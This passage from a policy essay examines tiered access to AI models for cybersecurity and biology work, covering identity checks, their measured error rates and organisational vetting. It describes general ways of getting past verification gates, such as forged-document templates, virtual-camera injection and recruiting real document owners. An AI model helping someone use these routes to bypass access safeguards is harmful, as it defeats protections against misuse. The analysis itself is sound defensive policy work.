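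The BDL proposal would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), from the same University of Virginia blog, argues that this exception would probably come too late. Much of the early research on the virus's spike protein might have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4. Researchers shared the first genome on 10 January 2020, and vaccine designers were using such data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. An expert panel would have had to lift the controls before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. A tiered rule for AI models would face the same problem during a fast-moving cyberattack, so it should specify in advance who can relax a tier and what event allows it.

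### Tiers already in use for cybersecurity

OpenAI describes three levels of access in Daybreak, its scheme for people who do defensive security work. Standard applies to anyone without approval and to approved users who have Daybreak switched off. Users at this level can still model threats, review code and patch it. Blue is for work such as sorting vulnerabilities by urgency, analysing malware, responding to incidents and confirming that patches work. Red is for advanced, authorised security assessments and controlled research into vulnerabilities.

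Each level opened the following models at the end of November 2026:

| Models | Standard | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported general models | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
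| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

The exception is for Blue users inside an organisation that already has Red approval. Only customers who already had access to an older model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, can still use it.

OpenAI therefore bases its requirements on both the model and the request. Users don't need approval for the newest general models, but having it changes which security requests those models will answer. Blue users gain nothing on the GPT-6.2 models and have to use older ones for sensitive work. The separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber is in effect a fourth level.

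Adults can apply for Blue as individuals but must secure their accounts with a hardware key. Individuals can't apply for Red, which OpenAI reserves for approved businesses, with a few exceptions. OpenAI reviews applications based on identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A customer can't get approval by buying a contract.

Several safeguards still apply after approval. Daybreak is off by default, so an administrator has to enable it for a user or project, and each request must use the Daybreak setting. An approved company may not test systems without permission or pass its access on to customers. OpenAI warns that its systems may still block, slow or reroute a request that looks offensive, high-risk or too ambiguous, and that the model may refuse. These limits reduce the damage from a wrongly approved user or a stolen login, but the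 hospital's approved team could also have a request refused during an attack.

Anthropic has two similar programmes, the Cyber Verification Program for security teams and the Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers. The cyber programme offers advanced capabilities on Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 and on two less capable models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic stores Mythos traffic for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, though some existing security customers are exempt. When Fable 5 launched, The Hacker News (2026) reported the same 30-day rule for all traffic on that model, which members of the public could use without vetting.

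Google decides who gets access mainly by type of organisation. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives "high-priority defenders", such as governments, healthcare providers and telecoms companies, early access to advanced models. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the participants as a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. A hospital fits that description well, but a freelance tester it hires may not, even though they do the same work.

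### A four-tier example

A provider with one general-purpose model could combine these ideas in four tiers.

| Tier | What it opens | What the user must show | Harm that justifies the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No check | Everyday work, explanations of known flaws, repair of code the user supplies | Nothing | None needed: public information already allows most of the harm |
| 2. Reachable account | Heavy or automated use | A working phone number or email address, and a payment method | Small harms that add up, such as mass phishing or a dangerous question split into pieces |
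| 3. Identified person | Malware analysis, vulnerability triage, scans of a named network | Identity, declared use and permission from the network's owner | A serious break-in at one organisation |
| 4. Vetted institution | New working exploits, restricted questions about pathogens | A checked organisation, named users and a project that a second person confirms | Mass casualties or the loss of essential services |

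Above the fourth tier sits whatever the provider refuses to everyone.

The tier 2 check makes extra accounts more expensive and gives the provider something to suspend, but it does not prove who anyone is. In tier 3, deterrence and tracing are useful because the victim can usually recover. This tier also requires the network owner's consent, since a name alone doesn't show permission. In tier 4, no penalty could undo a pandemic, so the provider has to exclude dangerous people beforehand, using evidence about each applicant's institution and project.

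A rough calculation can show whether a step is worth its cost. Suppose that *m* malicious users would otherwise get access, the check stops a share *s* of them, and each would have caused harm *H*. Suppose also that *N* honest users must pass the check at a cost *c* each, in fees, time and lost work. The step is worthwhile if

*m* × *s* × *H* > *N* × *c*.

To take invented figures, if a check costs each of 10,000 security workers $50, the total is $500,000. If it stops one of five attackers, it pays for itself when an average attack would do more than $500,000 of damage. Imposing the same check on a million ordinary users would raise the cost to $50 million, probably without stopping many more attackers. This is the main argument for basing checks on what users request. The formula overstates the benefit if attackers can switch to another provider's model. Even severe harm doesn't justify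 every check. *H* may be enormous for a biological attack, but if a determined attacker can easily pass the check, *s* is close to zero and honest users bear the cost for very little benefit.

### Security work that resembles an attack

The request to list every service on the hospital's network is hard to assign to a tier. If it goes in tier 1, the crew gets the list. If it goes in tier 4, a small hospital with one security employee may wait weeks for approval while its network stays exposed. Many routine tasks have this problem. A tester may have to try an attack to confirm that a patch stops it. Someone deciding which of fifty flaws to fix first has to work out which ones an intruder could use. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* calls it a major challenge to build cyber safeguards that are both strong and precise enough.

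Since the team and the crew send identical messages, the provider needs evidence about the target. General advice on finding exposed services could stay in tier 1, and a scan of a named network could go in tier 3, where the user must show the owner's permission. A provider could, for example, ask the user to place a code on the hospital's website, much as website owners already prove control of a site to get a security certificate. An outside crew would usually fail this test, but the resentful administrator would pass it, so the provider should also notify a second person at the hospital.

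Providers can also give users the results of a scan without letting them direct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when someone has direct access, because they can try to steer the model towards harm. The company's Claude Security product uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code, then returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. The customer can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. This lets many companies benefit from the model without the vetting that direct access requires.

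The results can still help an attacker. A suggested fix shows where the flaw is, and much of the software that hospitals run is open source, so the crew could submit a copy as their own project. They would then have to write the exploit themselves or with another model. Restricting outputs therefore justifies lowering the entry requirements, but not dropping them for scans that reveal unpatched flaws in widely used software.

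An organisation that applies during an attack cannot wait for a slow review, so hospitals and similar bodies should be able to get approval in advance and leave the access switched off until they need it. Daybreak's default settings already allow this.

### Who sets the tiers

The British defence think tank RUSI responded to the June order with *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary on how companies and governments decide who gets access. The commentary accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers, but it objects on grounds of accountability, asking who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what people can do if they are denied access.

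At present, AI companies mostly decide which uses need which identity check. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new centre of power, since a security firm's ability to compete now depends partly on which models it can use. Governments also have influence. For example, Anthropic is working with the US government to expand Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of critical software and infrastructure. RUSI worries that, without a common standard, officials can press each company separately. It contrasts a US executive order, which uses a classified threshold to define early government access, with the EU's AI Act, which sets out the regulator's powers of access in published law.

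OpenAI publishes which models each Daybreak level unlocks and which factors count in an application, but not how much each factor counts. One factor, the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, is especially hard to predict and probably favours large firms over a single tester at a rural hospital. Anthropic names the professions that may apply for Mythos 5.2 but doesn't explain on its product page what makes an organisation pass. Google disclosed less when it restricted Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners in July. According to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026), it had published no selection criteria.

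Daybreak does much worse on appeals. Some applicants who fail verification can try again, but OpenAI says its support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks. OpenAI removed some individual Blue users' access because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised, but told them to reapply under its current requirements, with no guarantee of getting access back. People in regions where Daybreak is unavailable can't get approval.

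OpenAI has a reason to keep some details secret, because impostors would study them, but a provider can publish what an applicant must prove without revealing how it spots forgeries. Bloomfield and colleagues propose stronger protections for pathogen data, including clear rules, a guaranteed deadline for decisions and an appeal to a neutral body. They cite the US National Institutes of Health, whose committees can take months to decide on requests for genetic data and whose decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal. Their plan calls for a new government board, but an AI company could adopt a deadline and an outside reviewer now. RUSI likewise suggests agreeing on minimum disclosure first and leaving formal standards until later. A provider that turns down the hospital's security team could start by telling the team which requirement it failed and, if the mistake was the provider's,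 restoring the team's access during the new check.

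## Checking a person's documents at a distance

In the four-tier example, users in the third and fourth tiers have to prove their identity, usually through a remote documentary check. The user photographs an identity document and then their own face with a phone, and software checks whether the document is genuine and whether the face matches its photo.

### From the prompt to the appeal

Anthropic asks only some Claude users for identity documents. It may ask when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. Anthropic hasn't listed the capabilities, and ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that it hasn't said what share of users it expects to check. Attackers have a harder time planning around checks they can't predict, but a hospital's security team could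 also face its first check in the middle of an incident.

Persona Identities, a verification company, runs the check for Anthropic. The user needs the physical document and a phone with a camera. Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences, state or provincial identity cards and national identity cards from most countries, if the document has a photo and is legible, undamaged and unexpired. It refuses student cards, employee badges, library cards, bank cards and temporary paper documents. It also refuses photocopies, scans, screenshots and photos of photos, because an image file is much easier to alter than a plastic card.

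Anthropic also refuses digital documents, including mobile driver's licences. This is harder to justify on security grounds, because it excludes some of the evidence that is hardest to forge. A picture of a licence on a screen proves very little, but some digital documents carry the issuer's digital signature, which a forger can't produce without the issuer's secret key. NIST reserves its highest rating, "superior", for evidence with this kind of protection. Anthropic's reason may be practical, since one procedure for physical cards works in most countries.

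Once the software has an image, it tests whether the document is authentic by checking for the correct format, signs of tampering, and security features such as holograms. If the document has a machine-readable strip, the software compares the strip's data with the printed text. NIST's standard also requires the software to test whether a physical document is in front of the camera.

A phone photo limits what these tests can find. In *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, a survey of research on forged identity documents, Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026) explain that an inspector holding a card can feel its surface and put it under ultraviolet light. A remote check has to work from images that may be blurred, badly lit or compressed. Reading the chip in a modern passport gives much stronger evidence, but many remote checks can't do it.

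A convincing card can carry false details, so the next step is to compare the name, date of birth and document number with records held by the issuer or another reliable source. The association of state motor vehicle administrators offers a service that does this for US driving licences. NIST requires such a comparison at every level of assurance, along with a search of death records to catch people using a dead person's identity. Anthropic's help page doesn't mention either step. A provider with users worldwide may find that some governments offer no records it can search.

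The user may then have to take a live selfie. A liveness test, also called presentation attack detection, checks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera and not a printed photo, a screen or a mask. In an active test, the user has to do something, such as blink or turn their head, while a passive test only analyses the image. Face-matching software then compares the selfie with the portrait on the document and accepts it if the two are similar enough. Requiring a closer match stops more impostors but also rejects more genuine users.

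These tests work against different kinds of impostor:

| What the applicant uses | Document test | Record comparison | Liveness test | Face match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forged card with an invented name and their own photo | May catch it | Should catch it | No help | No help |
| Someone else's stolen card | No help | Helps only if the theft is on record | No help | Should catch it |
| Someone else's card and a fake video of its owner | No help | Helps only if the theft is on record | May catch it | No help |
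| Their own genuine card | No help | No help | No help | No help |

A provider that skips the record comparison depends entirely on the document test to stop an impostor whose forged card carries their own photo. The selfie doesn't help, because the face on the card is the applicant's.

To exclude people under sanctions, the provider compares the name and date of birth with government lists, as banks do. This has to come after the other tests, since finding no match means nothing if the name is false. Many people share a name with someone on a list, so staff should check other details before refusing anyone. Anthropic cites legal compliance as one purpose of verification but doesn't say whether it screens users against sanctions lists.

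Users get several attempts to pass. Anthropic says most failures are resolved when the user retakes the photo in better light or tries a different document. Someone who runs out of attempts can ask for help through a form. NIST recommends that services also provide trusted referees, who are trained staff who can decide cases that the automated process can't handle. Users who pass can still be banned. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* lists being underage and having opened the account from an unsupported location among the reasons. Users can appeal against a ban to Anthropic's Safeguards team.

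Retries help forgers as well as honest users. If software accepts 5 per cent of forgeries and each attempt is independent, a forger with three attempts has a 14 per cent chance of passing. The real chance is probably lower for someone who submits the same card each time, because the card will tend to fail for the same reason. But a forger who learns why the card failed can correct the mistake. NIST therefore requires services to prevent failed applicants from working out which of their details matched the records.

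Persona holds the document images and selfies. Anthropic sets the rules for how long Persona keeps them, but ID Tech Wire notes that the help page gives no specific retention period. Anthropic can view the images on Persona's platform, for example during an appeal, but says it doesn't copy them or use them to train models. This arrangement keeps the images off Anthropic's systems, though someone could still steal them from Persona.

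### The US assurance levels

A rule that requires "identity verification" without specifying its strength would allow both a quick look at a photo and a meeting in person. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4) define three identity assurance levels (IALs) that a rule could cite. They also rate evidence as fair, strong or superior. Fair evidence can come from a bank or phone account, because the company that opened it should have checked the customer's identity. Strong evidence must include a facial image or other biometric and come from an issuer under regular public oversight. A driving licence would normally qualify. For superior evidence, the issuer must also have enrolled the person in an attended session and protected the data with a digital signature.

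| Level | Evidence required | How the applicant shows it is theirs | Attacks it is meant to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One suitable piece | A code, a login or a face comparison | Automated mass sign-ups, invented identities, misuse of stolen personal data |
| IAL2 | Two pieces, at least one of them strong, or one superior piece | Similar methods, usually for every piece | Basic forgeries, stolen documents, targeted deception |
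| IAL3 | At least what IAL2 requires | In person with a trained agent, who also collects a biometric | Advanced forgeries and more sophisticated deception |

Anthropic's check is closest to IAL1. According to NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*, one strong document is enough for IAL1 but not for IAL2. Face matching is optional at IAL1, so a provider that always requires a selfie exceeds the minimum in that respect. A passport with a chip can satisfy the evidence requirement for IAL2 by itself, but only if the service verifies the digital signature on the chip. If the user only photographs the passport, it counts as strong evidence, and the service needs a second piece of evidence to reach IAL2.

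Even the comparison with IAL1 is loose. IAL1 requires the service to compare the applicant's details with a reliable source and, after the check, to send a notice to a validated address, which can alert someone whose identity a thief has used. On its help page, Anthropic describes neither step and doesn't claim to meet the standard. The comparison would be about as loose for any AI provider that asks only for a photographed document and a selfie.

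A provider could move towards IAL2 fairly cheaply by asking for a second piece of evidence. For example, the user could log in to a bank account in the same name or return a code sent to a phone account that the service has validated. The service would also have to do the record comparison and verify that both pieces belong to the applicant. A thief with a stolen card would then also need control of one of the victim's accounts.

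In the four-tier scheme, IAL2 would suit the third tier, and IAL3 would suit the named users in the fourth. IAL3 requires meeting an agent in person, which is a heavy burden, but a hospital might need to send only one or two employees. NIST's guidelines don't cover whether a person is suitable for access, so the resentful hospital administrator would pass even an IAL3 check.

### Measured error rates

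The best public evidence on individual tests comes from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which tested commercial systems in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. The document part used genuine documents from Maryland and California, along with fakes supplied through the department's investigators. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven systems accepted too many fakes to meet the department's minimum standard. Four rejected too many genuine documents, and only one system met the standard on both measures.

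That system, from the company Microblink, accepted 0.88 per cent of fakes and rejected 3.15 per cent of genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Incode's system rejected 0.6 per cent of genuine documents but accepted 13.79 per cent of fakes. The worst system rejected more than 97 per cent of genuine documents and still accepted over 10 per cent of fakes.

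NIST limits false acceptance and false rejection to 10 per cent each in automated document tests. The figure follows a DHS recommendation made after an earlier trial. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes that trial, which tested 12 systems on 1,000 real and 1,000 fake state cards. Performance varied with the state that issued the card and the applicant's phone. Biometric Update reported that DHS withheld the detailed error rates to avoid helping fraudsters. The limit is generous, since a service could accept one forgery in ten and still comply, but Incode's 2025 result exceeded it.

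Face matching works much better. NIST allows at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons and one false non-match in 100. According to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*, DHS tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers in the 2025 trial. Ten systems met all the department's minimum standards, but three others failed to match more than half of genuine users to their own documents.

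Error rates for random impostors can understate the risk, however. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system made 11 times as many errors when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner. Shufti, one of the better vendors, reported a low rate of 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or one in 5,000, but only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable rates on this measure. A rule that limits false matches should therefore require tests to include similar-looking people.

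Liveness tests vary more. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, only one of 12 passive systems met the minimum standard for stopping attacks. That system accepted 1.7 per cent of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of genuine users. One active system stopped every attack but rejected 6 per cent of genuine users. NIST requires services to accept fewer than 7 per cent of such attacks. The earlier DHS trial also found that active tests failed 20 per cent of people aged 46 and over and 9 per cent of younger adults.

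Passive systems can reject many more genuine users in ordinary conditions, such as dim light. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive systems on 634 volunteers with three kinds of phone. Vendors had set their systems to reject about 1 per cent of genuine users. In office lighting, with staff guiding the volunteers, seven systems kept false rejections below 3 per cent on every phone. Four did so when an app took the selfie automatically, and only one did in dim light. One system that rejected almost nobody in the office rejected 66 per cent of genuine users on one phone in dim light. The study didn't test attacks, so it measures only how often the systems reject genuine users.

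*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how often a complete check rejects genuine users. The study, a collaboration with a US federal agency, the General Services Administration, tested five commercial products on 3,991 people, who used their own phones in their own surroundings. The best product rejected 10.5 per cent of genuine users, three others rejected between 14.3 and 15.8 per cent, and the fifth rejected 53.1 per cent. Participants weren't told whether they had passed, so the figures don't show how many would have succeeded on a second attempt. The products may also have improved since testing ended in April 2024.

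These rates are higher than those for most single tests partly because the errors accumulate. If a document test rejects 10 per cent of genuine users and a face match rejects 1 per cent of the rest, both tests are within NIST's limits, but about 11 per cent of genuine users fail before the liveness test adds its own errors. A rule should therefore limit false rejections for the whole process as well as for each part.

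The errors can also affect some groups more than others. One of the five products rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than its average. Two others had similar results for every group, so these disparities are avoidable. NIST requires that biometric performance for any demographic group be no more than 25 per cent worse than for the whole population, and that services publish the results. Without those figures, a hospital employee rejected by the software has little chance of proving bias.

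### Forged and AI-generated documents

Fake identity documents have become cheap. Yurii Nazarenko ran OnlyFake, a website that sold pictures of them for about $15 each. The site produced at least 10,000 and offered driving licences for every US state and passports for about 56 other countries, according to the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, 2026). Customers used the pictures to get round identity checks at financial companies. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) reports that North Koreans posing as ordinary IT workers also used the site, and that Nazarenko is free after a year in prison.

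OnlyFake sold image files. The files worked because many companies let customers upload a scan or photo. Anthropic requires a physical card, which should stop the simplest uses of such files. The protection this gives depends on how well the software can tell a real card in front of the camera from an image of one.

It is less clear how much AI has improved the forgeries themselves. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026), publicly available image models imitated the general look of a document but not the details of printing and material that an expert would examine. Vinogradov suspects that OnlyFake relied mainly on templates and only secondarily on AI. Consistent with this, Nazarenko told Cox that he made templates by hand, automated them, and added generative AI later.

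But Vinogradov judged a selection of images by expert inspection, while remote checks often rely only on software to examine a phone photo. Das and colleagues tested publicly available detection models on AI-generated cards of a kind the models hadn't seen. Even the best model missed more than 25 per cent of them when set to prioritise security. This doesn't contradict Microblink's 0.88 per cent, because DHS tested commercial products on different fakes, but it suggests that a low error rate on familiar forgeries may not last when forgers change their methods. A provider should therefore keep testing its software on new fakes.

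Attackers can also fake the video instead of the card. In an injection attack, they feed images into the verification software in place of the phone camera's footage. NIST warns that every kind of remote check is vulnerable to this to some extent, including a live video call with a trained agent. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters feed the right face into identity checks through virtual cameras* (2026) reports that the verification company Entrust found document fraud fell 19 per cent in a year, while detections of deepfakes (AI-generated or altered media) rose 165 per cent. Entrust sells protection against both, and its figures can't include fakes it missed. Better detection could also explain part of the rise in deepfakes. Still, physical counterfeits made up 61.1 per cent of the fraudulent documents Entrust caught, so providers need to defend against them as well as deepfakes.

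Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* reports that police in Spain recently arrested a man whom they accuse of posing as 30 people in 38 attempts to obtain false digital certificates. A lag in the video exposed his real face during a live identification. Providers shouldn't rely on such lags to catch impostors. NIST requires services to look for signs that images didn't come from a genuine camera, and to ask people on video calls to make random movements.

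A service can also search for one face under several names. NIST permits this after a privacy assessment, with at most one false alarm in every 1,000 searches. Among a million applicants, up to 1,000 innocent people could be wrongly matched to someone else, so NIST forbids services to refuse anyone because of a match until a person has reviewed it. The search would make it harder for a banned user to come back with a new document, but it requires the provider to keep a database of faces, which seriously reduces everyone else's privacy.

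None of these defences works when the real owner of a document completes the check for someone else. Entrust warns that scammers talk victims into completing verification with their own documents and faces. A ransomware crew could trick a stranger into doing this, or pay them to do it, and then use the account.

### A million applicants

To illustrate these error rates with invented figures, suppose a million people apply for access to a model and 100 of them are malicious. Sixty of the malicious applicants use genuine documents in their own names and 40 use forgeries. The check accepts 5 per cent of forgeries and rejects 3 per cent of genuine documents.

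The check stops 38 of the 40 forgers but also turns away about 30,000 of the 999,900 honest applicants. The other two forgers get in, along with the 60 malicious people who used their own documents. The 3 per cent error rate would reject about two of those 60 by accident, but they could try again, so the example counts them as passing.

Only about one in 790 of the people rejected is malicious. A failed check is therefore very weak evidence that someone is dangerous, and if a provider permanently banned everyone who failed, more than 99.8 per cent of those banned would be honest. Most rejected people need another attempt or help from staff. If nine in ten of the honest people eventually passed, about 3,000 would still have no access.

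The same applicants would fare differently with the rates that DHS measured for the two best document systems:

| Check | Malicious people stopped | Malicious people admitted | Honest people turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rates | 38 | 62 | About 30,000 |
| Microblink's rates | About 40 | About 60 | About 31,500 |
| Incode's rates | About 34 | About 66 | About 6,000 |
| No errors at all | 40 | 60 | None |

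With Microblink's error rates, a provider would keep out about five more forgers than with Incode's, but it would also turn away about 25,500 more honest people. That may be too many when the harm is modest and the provider can suspend an account. Turning away honest people is easier to accept for the most dangerous uses, where fewer people apply. Among 1,000 applicants, a 3 per cent error rate affects about 30 people, and staff could review every case.

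The table covers only document errors. The best complete product in the federal study had a rejection rate of 10.5 per cent. At that rate, about 105,000 out of a million honest people would fail at first.

Even a perfect check would admit the 60 malicious people with genuine documents, because they are who they claim to be. It would stop only two more people than the check in the invented example. The share of malicious users stopped, *s* in the cost formula used for setting tiers, therefore can't rise above 0.4 here. It could fall if rejected forgers bought access to verified accounts.

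Knowing the real names of those 60 would still help with deterrence and tracing, but to keep them out, the provider would need evidence about who employs them and what they are working on.

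## Checking an organisation and its purpose

In a legitimacy check, the provider establishes whether a user has a lawful reason for the access they want, mostly by examining the organisation they work for. The fourth tier of the example scheme depends on this check because tracing someone after a pandemic has started would be too late.

In biology, there is a further reason to check a user's institution. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that software can't reliably tell whether a newly designed protein would be dangerous, so a provider should consider who is asking as well as what the model produces. They add that most biological designs have no practical effect until someone tests them in a laboratory, which generally requires an institution or a formal collaboration. Asking for an institutional affiliation would therefore be a small burden for most honest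 researchers. This argument is convincing for specialised design tools but less so for a general model, because a journalist or a student may have a good reason to ask about a virus without ever entering a laboratory.

### What the provider has to establish

Suppose the hospital also has a virology laboratory, and one of its scientists wants to ask the restricted question about which features of viral surface proteins antibodies recognise. The provider must confirm that the hospital exists, that the scientist works there and is allowed to apply on its behalf, that the question fits the laboratory's work, and that someone at the hospital would notice misuse.

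A provider can easily confirm that a hospital exists by comparing its legal name, address and registration number with official records. Registration is much weaker evidence for a new company, which may be a front. A long trading history, premises and published research are harder to fake, so a provider should look for them when the possible harm is severe.

An email address at the hospital's domain is quick evidence that someone works there, but a former employee may still have one, and a thief may have stolen one. The provider could instead telephone the laboratory on a number it found independently, or look for the scientist's publications. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, a help page for a separate programme, requires applicants to hold a faculty or postdoctoral post and to have published relevant research in the past three years. If used to decide who can get help with dangerous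 biology, this test would shut out many industrial scientists, whose employers often keep results private. The provider must also confirm that the person on the staff list is the person who passed the identity check. Otherwise, an applicant could pass that check with their own passport and then claim someone else's job.

A technician may be a genuine employee of a hospital but have no authority to accept a contract on its behalf or promise that it will supervise its users. The provider therefore needs confirmation from an officer of the hospital, ideally someone other than the applicant.

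A stated purpose is only the applicant's word until the provider checks it against other evidence, such as the laboratory's grants or past papers. It should also be specific enough for the provider to tell when a later request falls outside it. A question about making a virus spread more easily would fall outside "choosing antibody targets for a respiratory vaccine", but "biomedical research" would cover almost anything a scientist might ask.

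The hospital's oversight matters because the provider sees only messages, while the hospital may know that an employee has just resigned in anger or is working on an unapproved project. The provider needs a named person at the hospital who reviews the list of users, removes people when they leave and reports problems.

### OpenAI's organisation verification

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a check called Verified Organization for developers who wanted to use its advanced models through the API. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that the check required a government-issued identity document from a supported country, and that each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it wanted to reduce unsafe use by a small minority of developers who deliberately broke its policies.

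The main published requirement for verifying an organisation was proof of a person's identity. A passport shows who applied, but it doesn't show that the organisation exists or employs them. Each person could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which made it harder to open several at once or return quickly after a ban. But one person could still verify a new organisation after each 90-day wait, and ten people working together could verify ten at a time.

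OpenAI now checks the business separately from the person. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, some products and models require one check and others require both. For the business check, applicants should be ready to give the organisation's legal name, address, official number and activities or intended use, and evidence that they are authorised to act for it. OpenAI may compare these with official records and screen the organisation for risk.

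The identity check is also stricter now. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, with no mention of 90 days. If that limit is permanent, the crew of ten would get ten organisations in total. It can also hurt honest users. Someone starting a second company may have already used their only verification, and a sole trader has no colleague to verify instead. People who fail the check keep the access they already had, which limits the damage from a mistaken refusal.

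### Access to OpenAI's biology models

OpenAI relies more heavily on organisation checks in biology. Its GPT-Rosalind models, which are for life sciences research, refuse fewer sensitive questions than its general models. OpenAI trained version 5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and described trusted access as the primary safeguard. If a malicious organisation passes the check, the model will refuse far fewer of its requests than a general model would.

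OpenAI released the newest version, GPT-Rosalind-6, on 30 October 2026. It gives users who pass the check answers to many questions that the general model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the two models have the same weights. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. On a test of knowledge about biological risks, Astra refused 29.2 per cent of questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent. With refusals counted as failures, Astra scored 63.3 per cent and GPT-Rosalind-6 78.3 per cent. Since the weights are the same, most of that 15-point gap probably comes from the refusals.

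GPT-Rosalind-6 still refuses requests to make biological weapons. It also refuses more often than version 5.5, which refused only 1.8 per cent of the same questions, so OpenAI now depends slightly less on the organisation check.

When OpenAI launched GPT‑Rosalind in April 2026, it offered the model only to qualified Enterprise customers in the United States (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). They had to be doing legitimate research with clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict access to approved users. OpenAI's application form, *Request access*, also required them to designate a person accountable for safety and to promptly remove users who no longer needed access. After submitting the form, the applicant showed a government identity document and gave basic business information.

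Eligibility has widened since then. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced access in May for vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) then extended the model to eligible organisations worldwide and offered a managed workspace to those without an Enterprise account. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* added sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories. The eligibility rules for GPT-Rosalind-6 were the same as for version 5.5. Individuals still can't apply on their own behalf.

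OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the current procedure. A verified member with authority to represent the organisation applies and describes the research, and a verified owner or administrator must later accept the terms and authorise activation. OpenAI doesn't appear to require two different people, so an owner who applies may be able to complete both steps alone. At US universities without an Enterprise agreement, the head of a laboratory applies through the academic plan. One laboratory's approval doesn't extend to others just because their members have email addresses at the same university.

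OpenAI divides approved organisations into two levels. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and it uses version 5.5 with extra safeguards and stricter monitoring. Research is for frontier biology and requires a further review. It includes a less restricted form of version 5.5, and a limited set of Research organisations can also use GPT-Rosalind-6.

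Organisations that only need OpenAI's general models for biology can use a separate programme. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires verifiable identity, affiliation and authority to apply, plus a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The customer also promises to have channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders, and a named person who oversees access. It must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. False information on the form is a breach of contract, and the customer must cover certain costs if a third party makes a claim over improper use.

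Much of the evidence about oversight therefore comes from the customer's own statements. The contract gives a hospital good reason to tell the truth because it has money and a reputation to lose, but a shell company with no assets has little reason to care about paying OpenAI's costs. OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time before or after approval, and it should do so for young organisations whose only evidence of oversight is ticked boxes.

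### Letting institutions vouch for researchers

Feldman and colleagues would give much of this work to research institutions. The three tiers in their framework are layers of protection that apply to every user, not levels of access.

In the first tier, a researcher applies through their university, company or laboratory. The institution confirms the researcher's identity and job, judges whether the proposed use is legitimate, and vouches for them. The company hosting the model keeps a list of institutions it trusts to do this. It could choose them by considering whether an institution has a biosafety committee, does federally funded research under established oversight, or has a good record. The host would require more for a model that designs whole genomes than for a small protein model, much as in Carter and Butchello's risk levels. It would also refuse anyone who is on certain US sanctions,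 terrorism and export lists or has been convicted under biological weapons laws.

In the second tier, software compares the sequences a model generates with known pathogens and checks them for hazardous functions. If it finds a match that the user's declared purpose doesn't explain, the host can freeze the output until a person reviews it. For example, a researcher designing an influenza vaccine might trigger an alert and then pass the review. Someone who said they were analysing mitochondrial genomes, the small sets of genes in a cell's energy-producing parts, would face closer questioning about the same output. As the paper acknowledges, comparison with known pathogens misses truly new designs, so this tier offers little protection against the most inventive users.

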